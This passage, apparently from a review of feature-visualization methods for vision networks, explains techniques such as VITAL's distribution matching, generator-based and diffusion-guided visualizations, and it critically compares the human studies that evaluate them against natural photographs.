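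The two networks' images also looked different. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, reported that the robust network's images had stronger face-like curves, while the ordinary network's mostly had altered textures, such as fur. Wang (*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, 2025) reported a similar advantage for robust networks in a larger study with five macaques and ten networks.

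These experiments test whether a network resembles a brain, not whether accentuated images explain the network to people. An image can accurately show what a network responds to even if a monkey's neurons don't respond to it. The experiments do show that the early-layer penalty doesn't guarantee changes that affect a biological visual system. The choice of network made a large difference, as it did when Zimmermann and colleagues tested synthetic images on people.

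Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this by how little fine detail varies between photographs, which means a model can give it far too much weight without making noticeably worse predictions. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with a weight of 1, and that this feature typically varies by 10 between photographs. A model that also gives a weight of 1 to a fine feature, which varies by 0.1, will typically be off by only 0.1. But an optimizer that follows the model's weights changes both features equally, so to raise the predicted response by 10, it adds 5 to each. The neuron's actual response rises by only 5, and the fine feature changes by 50 times its normal variation.

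Wang and colleagues therefore call for a form of accentuation that keeps its changes within the range of natural images. The same idea may help explain why people learn little from some synthetic images of a network's own units. The fine detail in these images does excite the unit, but if photographs hardly differ in that detail, knowing about it won't help people predict which photograph activates the unit more.

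Robust networks still differ from human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. On the images made so that it would disagree with another network, each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. An accentuated image from a robust network may therefore look clear to a person even though the network and the person would classify it differently.

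## Matching the internal activation statistics of natural images: VITAL

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, starts from noise, whereas feature accentuation starts from one photograph and exaggerates it. VITAL then adjusts this single image until the network's layers respond to it much as they respond to a set of about 50 photographs, rather than making the unit respond as strongly as possible.

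### Why maximizing leads to repetition

Activation maximization favors images that repeat the same feature. Suppose a channel detects eyes and has eight positions. A photograph of a dog might produce a response of 5 at two positions and 0 at the other six, an average of 1.25. A picture with eyes at all eight positions would average 5, so maximizing the average fills the picture with eyes.

Görgün and colleagues instead try to match the distribution of activations in natural images, which in this example is two fives and six zeros. A picture full of eyes would match it poorly. A visualization can still repeat a feature if the photographs do, as photographs of honeycomb would.

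To make an image, the program takes these steps:

1. Collect 50 real images, the *source images*. For a class unit, these are random training photographs of the class. For an inner unit, the program cuts the training photographs into 64-pixel patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, with no more than one from any photograph.
2. Run the source images through the network and record every channel's activations in four or five layers.
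3. Run an image of random noise through the same network and record the same activations.
4. Adjust the noise image's pixels to bring its activations closer to those of the source images.
5. Shift the image slightly and repeat steps 3 and 4.

One small penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, and another discourages extreme pixel values. A transparency mask like MACO's hides areas that barely changed. Generating an image takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for an inner unit, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

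### The sort-matching loss

The comparison in step 4 comes from research on artistic style transfer. For each channel, the program sorts the activations of the synthetic image and a source image, then pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. For example, if a channel has three positions, and the synthetic image produces 3, 1 and 2 while the source image produces 10, 30 and 20, the program pairs 3 with 30, 2 with 20 and 1 with 10.

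| Position | Synthetic image | Rank | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | largest | 30 | 27² = 729 |
| 2 | 1 | smallest | 10 | 9² = 81 |
| 3 | 2 | middle | 20 | 18² = 324 |

The loss is the mean of the last column, 1134/3 = 378. The targets are the source image's values, (10, 30, 20), reordered to (30, 10, 20) so that the strongest response stays where the synthetic image already has it. Comparing the images position by position would push the optimizer to copy the source image's layout. Once the program has found the targets, it treats them as fixed, so it can compute the gradient as for any squared error.

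Style transfer often matches only the mean and variance of each channel, which would be simpler but can miss differences between responses. For example, (4, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0) both have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, although the first has one strong spot and the second has two. Comparing the sorted values gives a loss of 1.5 between them. Görgün and colleagues chose sorting because the distributions they measured did not consistently follow any standard shape.

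With 50 source images, the program sorts each image's activations and averages the sorted lists. This works well if the images are alike. But if half of them produce (8, 8) in a stripe-detecting channel and the other half produce (0, 0), the target is (4, 4), which corresponds to faint stripes that appear in none of the images.

The loss also ignores which channels are active in the same place. An image with fur and an eye both on the left gives each channel the same set of values as one with the fur on the left and the eye on the right. The two images therefore match equally well at that layer, although the Gram matrix used in the diversity term differs between them. Deeper layers partly compensate because their detectors cover larger areas and can respond to an eye surrounded by fur. In tests on ResNet50, matching only the early layers reproduced colours and textures, while matching only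 the later layers brought out shapes but added more high-frequency noise.

Görgün and colleagues present the loss as ready to use without extra parameters, but they weighted the layers differently for each network. The final block counts 100 times as much as the others in DenseNet121 and a tenth as much in ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer. A researcher with a new network may have to find suitable layer weights by trial and error.

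### How the unit enters the picture

Matching all the activations would also reproduce the background. If a unit detects birds' beaks and most of its source patches include grass, channels that respond to grass will be active too, so the loss will be lower for images that contain grass.

For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a *relevance score*, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit's response. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the unit's activation and works backwards through the network, dividing that value among the earlier activations that produced it. If a beak-edge channel has an activation of 6 and a relevance of 0.5, the product is 3. A grass channel with an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0 gives 0, so the loss no longer pushes the image to include grass. Görgün and colleagues illustrate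 this with a ResNet50 unit that detects ears. One earlier channel responded to the ears and another to the background, but LRP marked only the ears as relevant.

This is how VITAL addresses the problem of the dog's eye, where photographs can't show whether the eye or the whole face matters. However, any error in the relevance scores carries over to the picture.

For class units, the standard version omits the relevance weighting, which makes it unclear how much the picture depends on the unit. In ResNet50, the matched layers end just before the class scores, so the loss does not include the weights that turn activations into a score for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Replacing those weights with random numbers would not change the picture if the source photographs stayed the same. The image shows how the network represents photographs of agarics, but not which parts of that representation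 contribute to the score.

Görgün and colleagues also tried the weighting on class units. The agaric image then showed little besides the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spore print, which suggests that the class score makes little use of the stem. They describe this as a tradeoff between making an image easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. The class images that did so well in their tests were made without the weighting.

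### One image for each cluster

Averaging is a particular problem for polysemantic units, because the different things they respond to, such as cats and cars, have little in common. VITAL handles these units by clustering 1,000 strongly activating patches and making a separate image from 50 patches in each cluster. This gave images of a burrito and a dog's body for one ResNet50 channel, and of a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a songbird for another. MACO's images activated these channels strongly but were hard to connect with any one of the objects.

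Nguyen and colleagues also started from clusters in 2016, but their images sometimes drifted away from them. In VITAL the cluster remains the target throughout, so the images have less room to drift. VITAL also needs no diversity term, which can add irrelevant features. Görgün and colleagues made ten cluster images for each of three classes, and these spread across the range of photographs in each class. They didn't test whether people understand a unit better with cluster images than with a single image.

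### The automatic scores

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class in five networks. They compared VITAL with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while also drawing on the statistics of real images. DeepInversion can't visualize inner units and doesn't work on transformers. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Images | ResNet50 names the right class | FID (lower is better) | CLIP names the right class |
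|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

CLIP is a separate network that matches images to text. It compared each image with descriptions of every class, such as "a photo of a tiger", and selected the closest match.

VITAL's design largely guarantees its good scores in the first two columns. This version of FID uses ResNet50's second-to-last layer, which holds the average activation of each channel in the last block. VITAL matches the activations in that block, so it matches their averages too. The class scores are weighted sums of the same averages, so an image that closely matches them should get about the same scores as the photographs. In an example from the paper, ResNet50 gave real tiger photographs a probability of 0.863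 for "tiger" and 0.136 for "tiger cat", and it gave VITAL's tiger image 0.861 and 0.138.

FID is more informative for images made from networks other than ResNet50, because VITAL did not use ResNet50's activations to make them. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, VITAL's FID computed from ResNet50's features was 88.6, and MACO's was 369.6. CLIP, another independent measure, recognized between 56% and 68% of VITAL's images across the five networks, compared with 4% to 18% of MACO's. For one transformer, ViT-L-16, it recognized more of VITAL's images than of the real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%), perhaps because an averaged image has more of its class's typical features and less clutter.

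MACO did much worse here than in its own paper, where other networks recognized 64% to 91% of its images. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the size of VITAL's lead may depend partly on how well MACO suited this setup. Görgün and colleagues tried MACO at a higher resolution and found those images easier to read, but every classifier recognized fewer of them.

The scores don't show whether the recognizable content comes from the unit or from the source photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the source images, CLIP's recognition of the visualizations fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, even though the unit was the same and ResNet50 still named the right class for 99.9% of them. Source images chosen at random, without regard to class or activation, gave incoherent pictures. VITAL doesn't need many photographs, though, if they are well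 chosen. With only five, CLIP recognized 57.6% of the visualizations, and with 100 it recognized slightly fewer than with 50.

### Weaker results for inner units

Inner units have no class names, so their images can't be tested with CLIP. Görgün and colleagues instead used AUC to compare how strongly 90 inner units in ResNet50 responded to the synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from that set. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26.

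VITAL's score of 0.56 is close to its target, since a perfect match with the strongest photographs would score about 0.5. Surprisingly, images optimized for high activation fell below the photographs, although in the 2020 study such images activated their units far more strongly than photographs did. The random crops and noise that Görgün and colleagues used for both methods may explain most of the difference, since they limit the activation the optimizer can reach. The measure tests only whether an image excites the unit, so it doesn't show whether a person can learn anything from the image.

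### Where the images fail

VITAL's images are not photorealistic, and Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to Manet's paintings. People found scenes with a complicated layout, such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner, hard to interpret. The images of a Persian cat and a husky had unrealistic structure, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to local detail being lost when distributions are matched. In their conference talk, they said the images also sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for non-rigid objects. One would expect this from a loss function that ignores where each response occurs, since a cat has many possible poses and nothing makes the optimizer settle on one.

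Some of the VITAL images for ViT-L-32 didn't show the intended class at all. The images for "scorpion" and "water snake" didn't clearly show either animal. ViT-L-32 recognized only 89.6% of its VITAL images, while the other four networks each recognized more than 99% of theirs.

### Ratings and free descriptions

The first human study had 58 volunteers, most of them aged 25 to 34, who filled in an online form with three parts:

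- **Class images and a word.** Participants rated how well images for ten classes matched the class name, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).
- **Inner units and photographs.** For ten inner units, they saw crops of photographs that strongly activated the unit and rated how well VITAL's and MACO's images reflected them, on the same scale.
- **Images without a label.** They described nine class images in their own words. Each participant saw only one method's image for each class, so nobody could use a clear image of an espresso to decipher a poor one.

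Görgün and colleagues reported about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 for VITAL as for other methods in the first two parts. For the third, a language model scored how close each description was in meaning to the class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the others'. At the 5th percentile, VITAL scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for DeepInversion and MACO.

The free descriptions are the best evidence in this study because participants had only the image to work from. They show that people can tell what VITAL's class images depict. But the correct answer was the class name, so a participant could score well without learning anything about the network beyond the name of the unit. An ordinary photograph of an espresso would probably have scored at least as well.

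The ratings of inner units have a different weakness. Participants judged how much a synthetic image resembled strongly activating photographs, and VITAL makes its images by matching the activations of such photographs, while MACO does not use them. VITAL's higher ratings show that the matching produces a resemblance people can see, which was not certain in advance. But on this measure one of the photographs would get the best possible score, and if the unit responds only to a small part of what the photographs have in common, an image that correctly shows just that part might get a low rating.

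### Choosing between two options

In the second study, 42 people made predictions in a task that followed Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task and its 2023 version by Fel and colleagues. Görgün and colleagues told participants that the study examined whether the images help people predict how changes such as occlusions affect parts of the network. The study covered four class units and nine inner units of ResNet50, all chosen at random. Participants also rated their confidence, up to 3.

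| Method | Class units: correct | Confidence | Inner units: correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.24% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
| MACO | 92.86% | 2.51 | 88.89% | 2.14 |
| Fourier method | 90.48% | 2.45 | 87.30% | 2.05 |

Görgün and colleagues did not publish the number of answers behind these percentages, but we can infer it from the study's layout. The test of inner units used three methods and three subsets of questions. If each subset showed three units per method and each of the 42 participants completed one subset, each method received 42 × 3 = 126 answers. The published percentages then correspond exactly to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers. The same reasoning gives 42 answers per method for the class units, with 42, 42, 39 and 38 correct.

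On this reconstruction, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers for inner units and three for class units. For inner units, Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, gives p ≈ 0.10 against MACO and p ≈ 0.04 against the Fourier method. Both values are probably too low, because the test treats all the answers as independent when they come from only 42 people and nine units. One or two units with misleading MACO images could account for the whole eight-answer lead.

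The high scores are also a reason for caution. In 2021, crowd workers who saw images made with the 2017 method chose correctly in only 67% of trials on inner units. In VITAL's study, people who saw images made with a similar method chose correctly in 87% of trials. Görgün and colleagues used a different network and different photographs, and at least one of these changes must have made the questions much easier. When questions are easy, better visualizations can raise scores only a little, and people may be able to answer without any. People in MACO's pilot study did well on class units without seeing visualizations. VITAL's study had no such group, so we can't tell how much the visualizations contributed to VITAL's 95% score.

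Even people who use the image to choose correctly may not understand the unit. Colin and colleagues show an activation-prediction trial that people can solve just by seeing that the unit isn't a corn detector. VITAL's study used a different display, but any choice between two options can allow this kind of shortcut.

### Photographs as the raw material

Neither study tested photographs as an alternative to synthetic images by asking a group of participants to predict a unit's behaviour from photographs alone. Participants only used photographs as a standard for judging the synthetic images of inner units, and VITAL used them to generate all its images. Such a group would have been easy to add, since VITAL already selects the 50 patches that activate each inner unit most.

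This matters more for VITAL than for earlier methods. Olah and colleagues optimized images from noise partly to find out what a unit responds to without relying on a dataset. VITAL can't start on an inner unit without the unit's natural exemplars, so the user already has them, and the finished image summarizes them. If a fault in the network depends on something that no source image contains, such as an emoji, nothing in VITAL steers the image toward it, but activation maximization might find it.

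A summary can still be useful. People in the human tests saw at most nine exemplars of a unit, whereas VITAL draws on 50, and an odd photograph among the 50 has little influence on the average. Having one small picture per unit also makes it easier to see many units at once. Görgün and colleagues use VITAL this way in diagrams of the three channels that matter most to a class. The diagram for "pineapple" includes channels that respond to collections of fruit. They take this as a sign that the network has learned too much from training photographs of fruit displays. Looking through 50 patches for each channel would probably reveal the same thing, but more slowly.

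The summary may also leave out things that the exemplars show. The loss constrains only what the network's layers represent, so the optimizer can get a detail of the photographs wrong if the network doesn't represent it. A viewer who compares the image with the photographs might learn something from such an error. But errors also arise because the loss doesn't account for position and averages over different images, and the viewer can't tell which kind of error they are seeing.

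The relevance weighting is the part of VITAL most likely to give people information that plain photographs don't, but it doesn't require a synthetic image. The same LRP scores could be used to fade out the grass in the 50 patches, leaving the beaks visible in real photographs. If people predicted a unit's behaviour as well from nine of these masked patches as from VITAL's synthetic images, the optimization would add only convenience.

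### Follow-up work

No later study appears to have repeated VITAL's human tests or compared its images with photographs. The closest successor is EnergyDPS, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues present in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They group VITAL with activation maximization, although VITAL's loss has no term that rewards higher activation. They criticize dataset photographs as well.

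Zhou and colleagues object to showing a unit's top photographs because the selection depends on an activation cutoff. Strong activations are rare, so most images that pass a high cutoff lie just above it, and a small change in the cutoff can change much of the selection. They prefer to keep all natural images and weight each in proportion to e^(βs), where s is its activation and β sets how strongly the weights favour high activations. With β = 0.5, an image with an activation of 6 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with an activation of 2.

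They prove that, for the same average activation, this weighting never moves the collection further from ordinary images than a cutoff does, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In a simulation with points on a plane instead of images, they measured the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. At the highest activation they tried, the distance from the original points was 0.62 with a cutoff and 0.51 with the weighting.

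The objection applies to VITAL too, since its 50 source patches for an inner unit are the ones that pass such a cutoff. Görgün and colleagues varied the number of source images only for class units, for which they chose the photographs at random, so we don't know how much an inner unit's image would change with 100 patches instead of 50.

EnergyDPS generates new images with approximately these weights by steering a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic pictures. Zhou and colleagues applied EnergyDPS to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Each feature is a pattern across many units. Earlier methods such as DiffExplainer steer a diffusion model with text prompts. Zhou and colleagues argue that these prompts lose information about the feature.

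## Using a generative model to keep images realistic

EnergyDPS relies on a separate model, called a *learned image prior*, that has already learned what photographs look like. The most direct way to keep visualizations natural with such a model is to search only among images it can produce. The optimizer adjusts the model's input instead of pixels or waves, and the model turns that input into a picture.

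### Deep generator networks

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a *deep generator network*, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers (the *code*) into an image. The code has the same format as the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The generator had already been trained to rebuild photographs from that layer's activations. This training favored images that resembled the original photograph, produced similar activations in CaffeNet, and were hard for another network to distinguish from real images.

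If y is the code, G(y) the generator's image and f the unit's activation, the aim is to find

y* = arg max [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ], and then x* = G(y*).

The program works as follows:

1. Feed a code to the generator to get an image.
2. Run the image through the network under study and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute how the activation would change with each number in the code, working back through both networks, whose weights stay fixed.
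4. Adjust the code to raise the activation.
5. Clip each number to a range typical of real photographs, and repeat.

The range in step 5 runs from 0 to three standard deviations. If a number in the code has a standard deviation of 2 across real photographs, the optimizer can't raise it above 6. Clipping to this range improved the images substantially, and the penalty on large codes was small (λ = 0.005).

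Codes from CaffeNet's earlier layers worked less well and produced images with repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because each number in such a code describes only a small area of the image, so the code doesn't determine whether the image contains one robin or four. In the late layer, each number depends on the whole image.

The class images looked more realistic than those from any earlier method. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's, and training a new generator for every network would take a lot of computation. For inner units, colours and textures were more realistic than in the images Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made by starting from averaged photographs, but human and animal faces came out badly. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by eye and did not test the images on other people. They found no correlation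 between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Later methods use Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text prompts. It starts from random noise and repeatedly estimates and removes part of the noise. At each step it makes one estimate using the prompt and another using an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

estimate = ε(C) + w[ ε(C) − ε(∅) ].

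C is the encoded prompt, ∅ is the encoded empty prompt, ε is the estimated noise, and w is the strength of the exaggeration. If one entry of the estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, then w = 3 changes the entry to 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used a version of this process in which the same noise and prompts always give the same image. The unit's activation is then a differentiable function of those inputs, so an optimizer can adjust them. To visualize a unit in a classifier's last layer before the class scores, the program takes these steps:

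1. Find the five training photographs that activate the unit most, and have a vision-language model list the objects in them.
2. Generate eight images of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a ..." and keep the object with the highest average activation.
3. Starting from that prompt and random noise, run the whole denoising process to get an image.
4. Cut random crops from the image, add a little noise and measure the unit's average activation.
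5. Work back through every denoising step to compute how the starting noise and the encoded prompts affect the activation.
6. Adjust them and return to step 3.

Each denoising step has its own copy of the two encoded prompts, and the optimizer can move these copies to values that match no words. This helps when a unit responds to something more specific than a word describes. Augustin and colleagues show four units of an SE-ResNet, a convolutional classifier, that all respond to water. Plain images of "water" activated some of them only weakly. The optimized images activated them more than any training photograph did, and each unit responded strongly only to its own kind of water.

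### How much comes from the generator

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that if an optimized image for a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. Others made the same argument about the dog's eye.

A generator weakens this argument. It learned from photographs in which mowers stand on grass, so it may draw grass around any mower, even if the unit ignores grass. Fel and colleagues objected to learned priors for this reason when they introduced MACO, as did Görgün and colleagues when they introduced VITAL. If the picture looks convincing, a viewer can't tell how much of it comes from the network under study and how much from the generator.

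The generator can also leave things out. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a weakness in a classifier if Stable Diffusion can't generate the images that expose it. When they tried to turn a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion hadn't learned the word and at first generated a person. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, lists not needing the network's training images as an advantage of strong priors. But the generator introduces biases and gaps from its own training images.

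Supporters of generators can reply that researchers don't have to trust the picture, because they can measure how the network responds to it. Nguyen and colleagues went further by changing what the networks learned. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the first network, they altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rearranging the pieces; for the second, by swapping colour channels; and for the third, by blurring. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, respectively.

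This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose normal layout, colour and sharpness on every unit. It is weaker evidence about local details, such as grass under a mower, because all three alterations affected whole images. A modern diffusion model may also push images toward what is typical more strongly than the 2016 generator did.

### What measured activations can show

A high activation shows that something in the image excites the unit, but it doesn't show which part. It also may not show that the optimization helped. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) optimized the words of a Stable Diffusion prompt so that the images would activate a chosen unit. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, they generated 100 images and counted how many a robust ResNet50 assigned to the right class.

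| Prompt | Classes with relevant features | Classes with incidental features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| Optimized words | 87.9% | 63.0% |

The network's five most important features belong to the object in the first group of 15 classes, such as "tiger", but are things that accompany the object in the second, such as "snorkel". For the first group, the class name scored almost as high as the optimized words, so a high score could come almost entirely from the way Stable Diffusion already depicts a tiger. Comparing the score with that of an unoptimized prompt is therefore more informative than the score alone, and the comparison shows a clear contribution from the classifier only in the second group.

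Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether a misleading first word would bias the result, for example by starting the search for "tiger" from "lion". The average score was 76.8% with a misleading start and 75.4% without one. The search can apparently recover from a bad first word, but every run used the same diffusion model, so the test doesn't measure that model's own biases. Repeating the visualization with a generator trained on different pictures would check for them more directly.

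*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that hidden neurons in two convolutional classifiers activated significantly less for Stable Diffusion images than for real ones. If an edited photograph activates a unit less than the original, part of the drop may therefore come from the generator redrawing it. A fairer baseline would be the same photograph redrawn by the generator without the edit.

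### Editing a photograph to raise or lower a unit's activation

Controlled edits are a stronger check, because they show what changes along with the activation. Feature accentuation edits photographs without a generator. Augustin and colleagues do it with Stable Diffusion, in what they call *neuron counterfactuals*. The program first finds starting noise and encoded prompts that reproduce the photograph x₀. It then looks for an image x that maximizes

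f(x) − w‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²,

where the mask S is 1 on the main object and 0 on the background. The penalty protects the object but lets the background change. (The full objective has a second penalty of the same form on the compressed image.) To lower the activation, the program reverses the sign of f.

They applied this to units that other researchers had labelled as responding to a class's usual surroundings. Raising the activation of a unit linked to "fiddler crab" added sand to the image, and lowering it removed the sand. A unit linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The classifier's confidence in these classes changed greatly even though the animals themselves barely changed.

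The penalty pushes the changes into the background, so background changes alone don't prove that a unit responds to the background. Augustin and colleagues therefore used heatmaps to compare four of these units with four that others had labelled as responding to the object. On average, 77% to 86% of the heat fell outside the object for the first group, compared with 31% to 50% for the second.

These edits partly address the objection because they show that something in the altered area affects the unit, which a single convincing picture can't show. But the generator may change several things at once. If a unit responds only to a pale, grainy texture, the generator may add a whole beach, with shells and different light. Finding out which of these changes matters would require separate edits and new measurements for each.

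An image can also pass the activation check and still be unclear. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented Vis-Lens, which edits a numerical summary of an image and uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the result. Training gathers the summaries of images that strongly raise a unit's activation around one point, and the summaries of those that strongly lower it around another. Vis-Lens edits an image by moving its summary towards one of these points. For one unit in a vision transformer, it produced images with higher activations than an earlier method did, but Zhao and colleagues found the underlying concept ambiguous. They leave human experiments to future work.

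### Visualizing features inside a diffusion model

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, from May 2026, applies feature visualization to Stable Diffusion, so the generator is the network under study. It visualizes single channels and also features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

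A feature can play different roles early and late in the denoising process, so the program chooses up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the strongest. It then makes a starting image by *steering*, which means artificially strengthening the feature while the model generates a picture. Next, it optimizes the compressed form of this image for 100 steps to raise the feature's activation. Without the steered start, optimization ended in noise for every feature tested.

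Starting the optimization from a steered image can also make it unclear where the content of the result came from. Steering shows what a feature causes the model to draw, while optimization should show what activates the feature, and a viewer may confuse the two if the starting image remains visible. For a feature that otherwise produced human figures, the result at one denoising step was a plain image much like its starting image.

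The clearest success was a feature whose optimized images all had strokes running from top left to bottom right. These images reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4. The steered images had no such diagonal, so the optimization must have added it. The dataset examples had no object or texture in common, but they shared the diagonal layout, which would be hard to spot from the examples alone, according to the paper.

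That is plausible, but the researchers tested it only by looking at optimized images beside dataset examples and steering results. They also chose settings by eye, for instance running each feature with and without added noise and reporting whichever version looked better. Nobody who was unaware of the optimized images tried to name the pattern from the dataset examples.

### Human studies of generated images

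No published study appears to have tested whether people predict an inner unit's behaviour better from a generator's images than from natural exemplars. None appears to have made this comparison for images edited to raise or lower a neuron's activation either.

Augustin and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to rate edits that changed a photograph from one class to another, some made with their method, DiG-IN, and some with an earlier diffusion method. The volunteers did not rate visualizations of neurons. They rated 76.0% of the DiG-IN edits as realistic, compared with 40.4% for the earlier method. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and the earlier method in 18.1%. The volunteers saw four training photographs of the target class for reference, but no group judged the classifier from photographs alone.

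Carnemolla and colleagues did test images of inner units. They showed 100 crowd workers a photograph with the region that activated a unit highlighted, next to a generated image, and asked what kind of similarity the two had, if any. Workers chose "none" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. They saw a similarity of meaning or context more often with DEXTER, and of shape, colour or texture more often with DiffExplainer. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.032). As in VITAL's ratings of inner units, natural exemplars were the standard for judging the generated images and were not tested as an alternative to them.

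*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describes two studies of DiffEx, which edits images to explain a classifier. In the first, 50 people judged whether the edits showed the intended attribute without changing anything else, with favourable results. In the second, 35 people compared explanations of edited bird images, and DiffEx did significantly better than Grad-CAM heatmaps and StylEx, another editing method. But only DiffEx came with a written label for the edited attribute, which may explain its lead. Neither study used natural exemplars as a separate explanation.

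In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) make the closest comparison with unaltered images. They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of computer-drawn animal that differed in leg position. The classifier also relied on the animals' colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of their body parts. Participants judged whether the classifier used each of five attributes.

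Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and analyzed data from 192. Of these, 62 saw images edited using the classifier itself, an *invertible network*, which can run backwards from its internal numbers z to an image. The classifier's score is w·z + b, so adding αw to z raises the score by exactly α(w·w). Running the network backwards from the new z then shows the edited animal, without a second model. Another 71 people saw unaltered images sorted by the classifier's score.

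| Attribute | Correct with edits | Correct with sorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.441). Edits helped people notice the legs and colour, but made them worse at recognizing that the background didn't matter. The study covered only one class output and artificial animals, so it doesn't show how edits compare with photographs for inner units.

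It bears on the attribution problem because there was no separate generator that could account for the background. The edits changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for leg position. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

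## How the human tests differ and what a fair comparison needs

Researchers have tested most of these methods on people, but the tests used different tasks, units and baselines, so the published scores can't be ranked directly. The table lists the main tests. "Fourier method" is the later name for the 2017 method.

| Method and study | People | Units | Task | Compared with | Natural exemplars a rival? | Result |
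|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method, Borowski and colleagues | 10, then 23 | 45, then 80 inner units | Activation prediction | Natural exemplars | Yes | 82% against 92% for natural exemplars, then 72% against 91% |
| Paired display, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 50 per group | 18 inner units | Occlusion | Synthetic, natural, blurred or no images | Yes | 67%, the same as natural exemplars; 60% with no images |
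| Varied sets, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | At least 63 per network and kind of image | 84 inner units in each of seven networks | Activation prediction | Natural exemplars | Yes | Natural exemplars ahead in all seven |
| MACO, Fel and colleagues | 174 | 19 class outputs in each of three networks | Occlusion | Fourier method, no images | No | Odds of a right answer 1.9 times the Fourier method's |
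| *Feature Accentuation* | 293 | 50 inner units | Choice between two similar crops | One natural exemplar, no images | Yes, but only one | 58.4% against 55.9% for the exemplar and 50.3% for no images |
| VITAL, Görgün and colleagues | 58 | Class outputs and 10 inner units | Ratings and descriptions | MACO, DeepInversion | No | About ten times as many high ratings |
| VITAL, Görgün and colleagues | 42 | 4 class outputs, 9 inner units | Occlusion | MACO, Fourier method, DeepInversion | No | Inner units: 95% against 89% for MACO and 87% for Fourier |
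| DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues | 100 | Inner units | Judging similarity to a photograph | DiffExplainer | No | Fewer answers of "none" |
| Edits by an invertible network, Sixt and colleagues | 62 and 71 | One class output | Judging which attributes matter | Unaltered computer drawings | No photographs | 84.5% against 80.8%, not significant |

In every test with a full set of natural exemplars, the synthetic images came from the 2017 method. Researchers compared feature accentuation with a single photograph, and they compared MACO, VITAL and DEXTER only with other synthetic images or with no images at all.

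### The Fourier method in two studies

The MACO and VITAL studies both tested the Fourier method, and their results seem to conflict. People who saw Fourier images did not do significantly better than people who saw none in MACO's study, but they chose correctly in 87% of trials on inner units in VITAL's.

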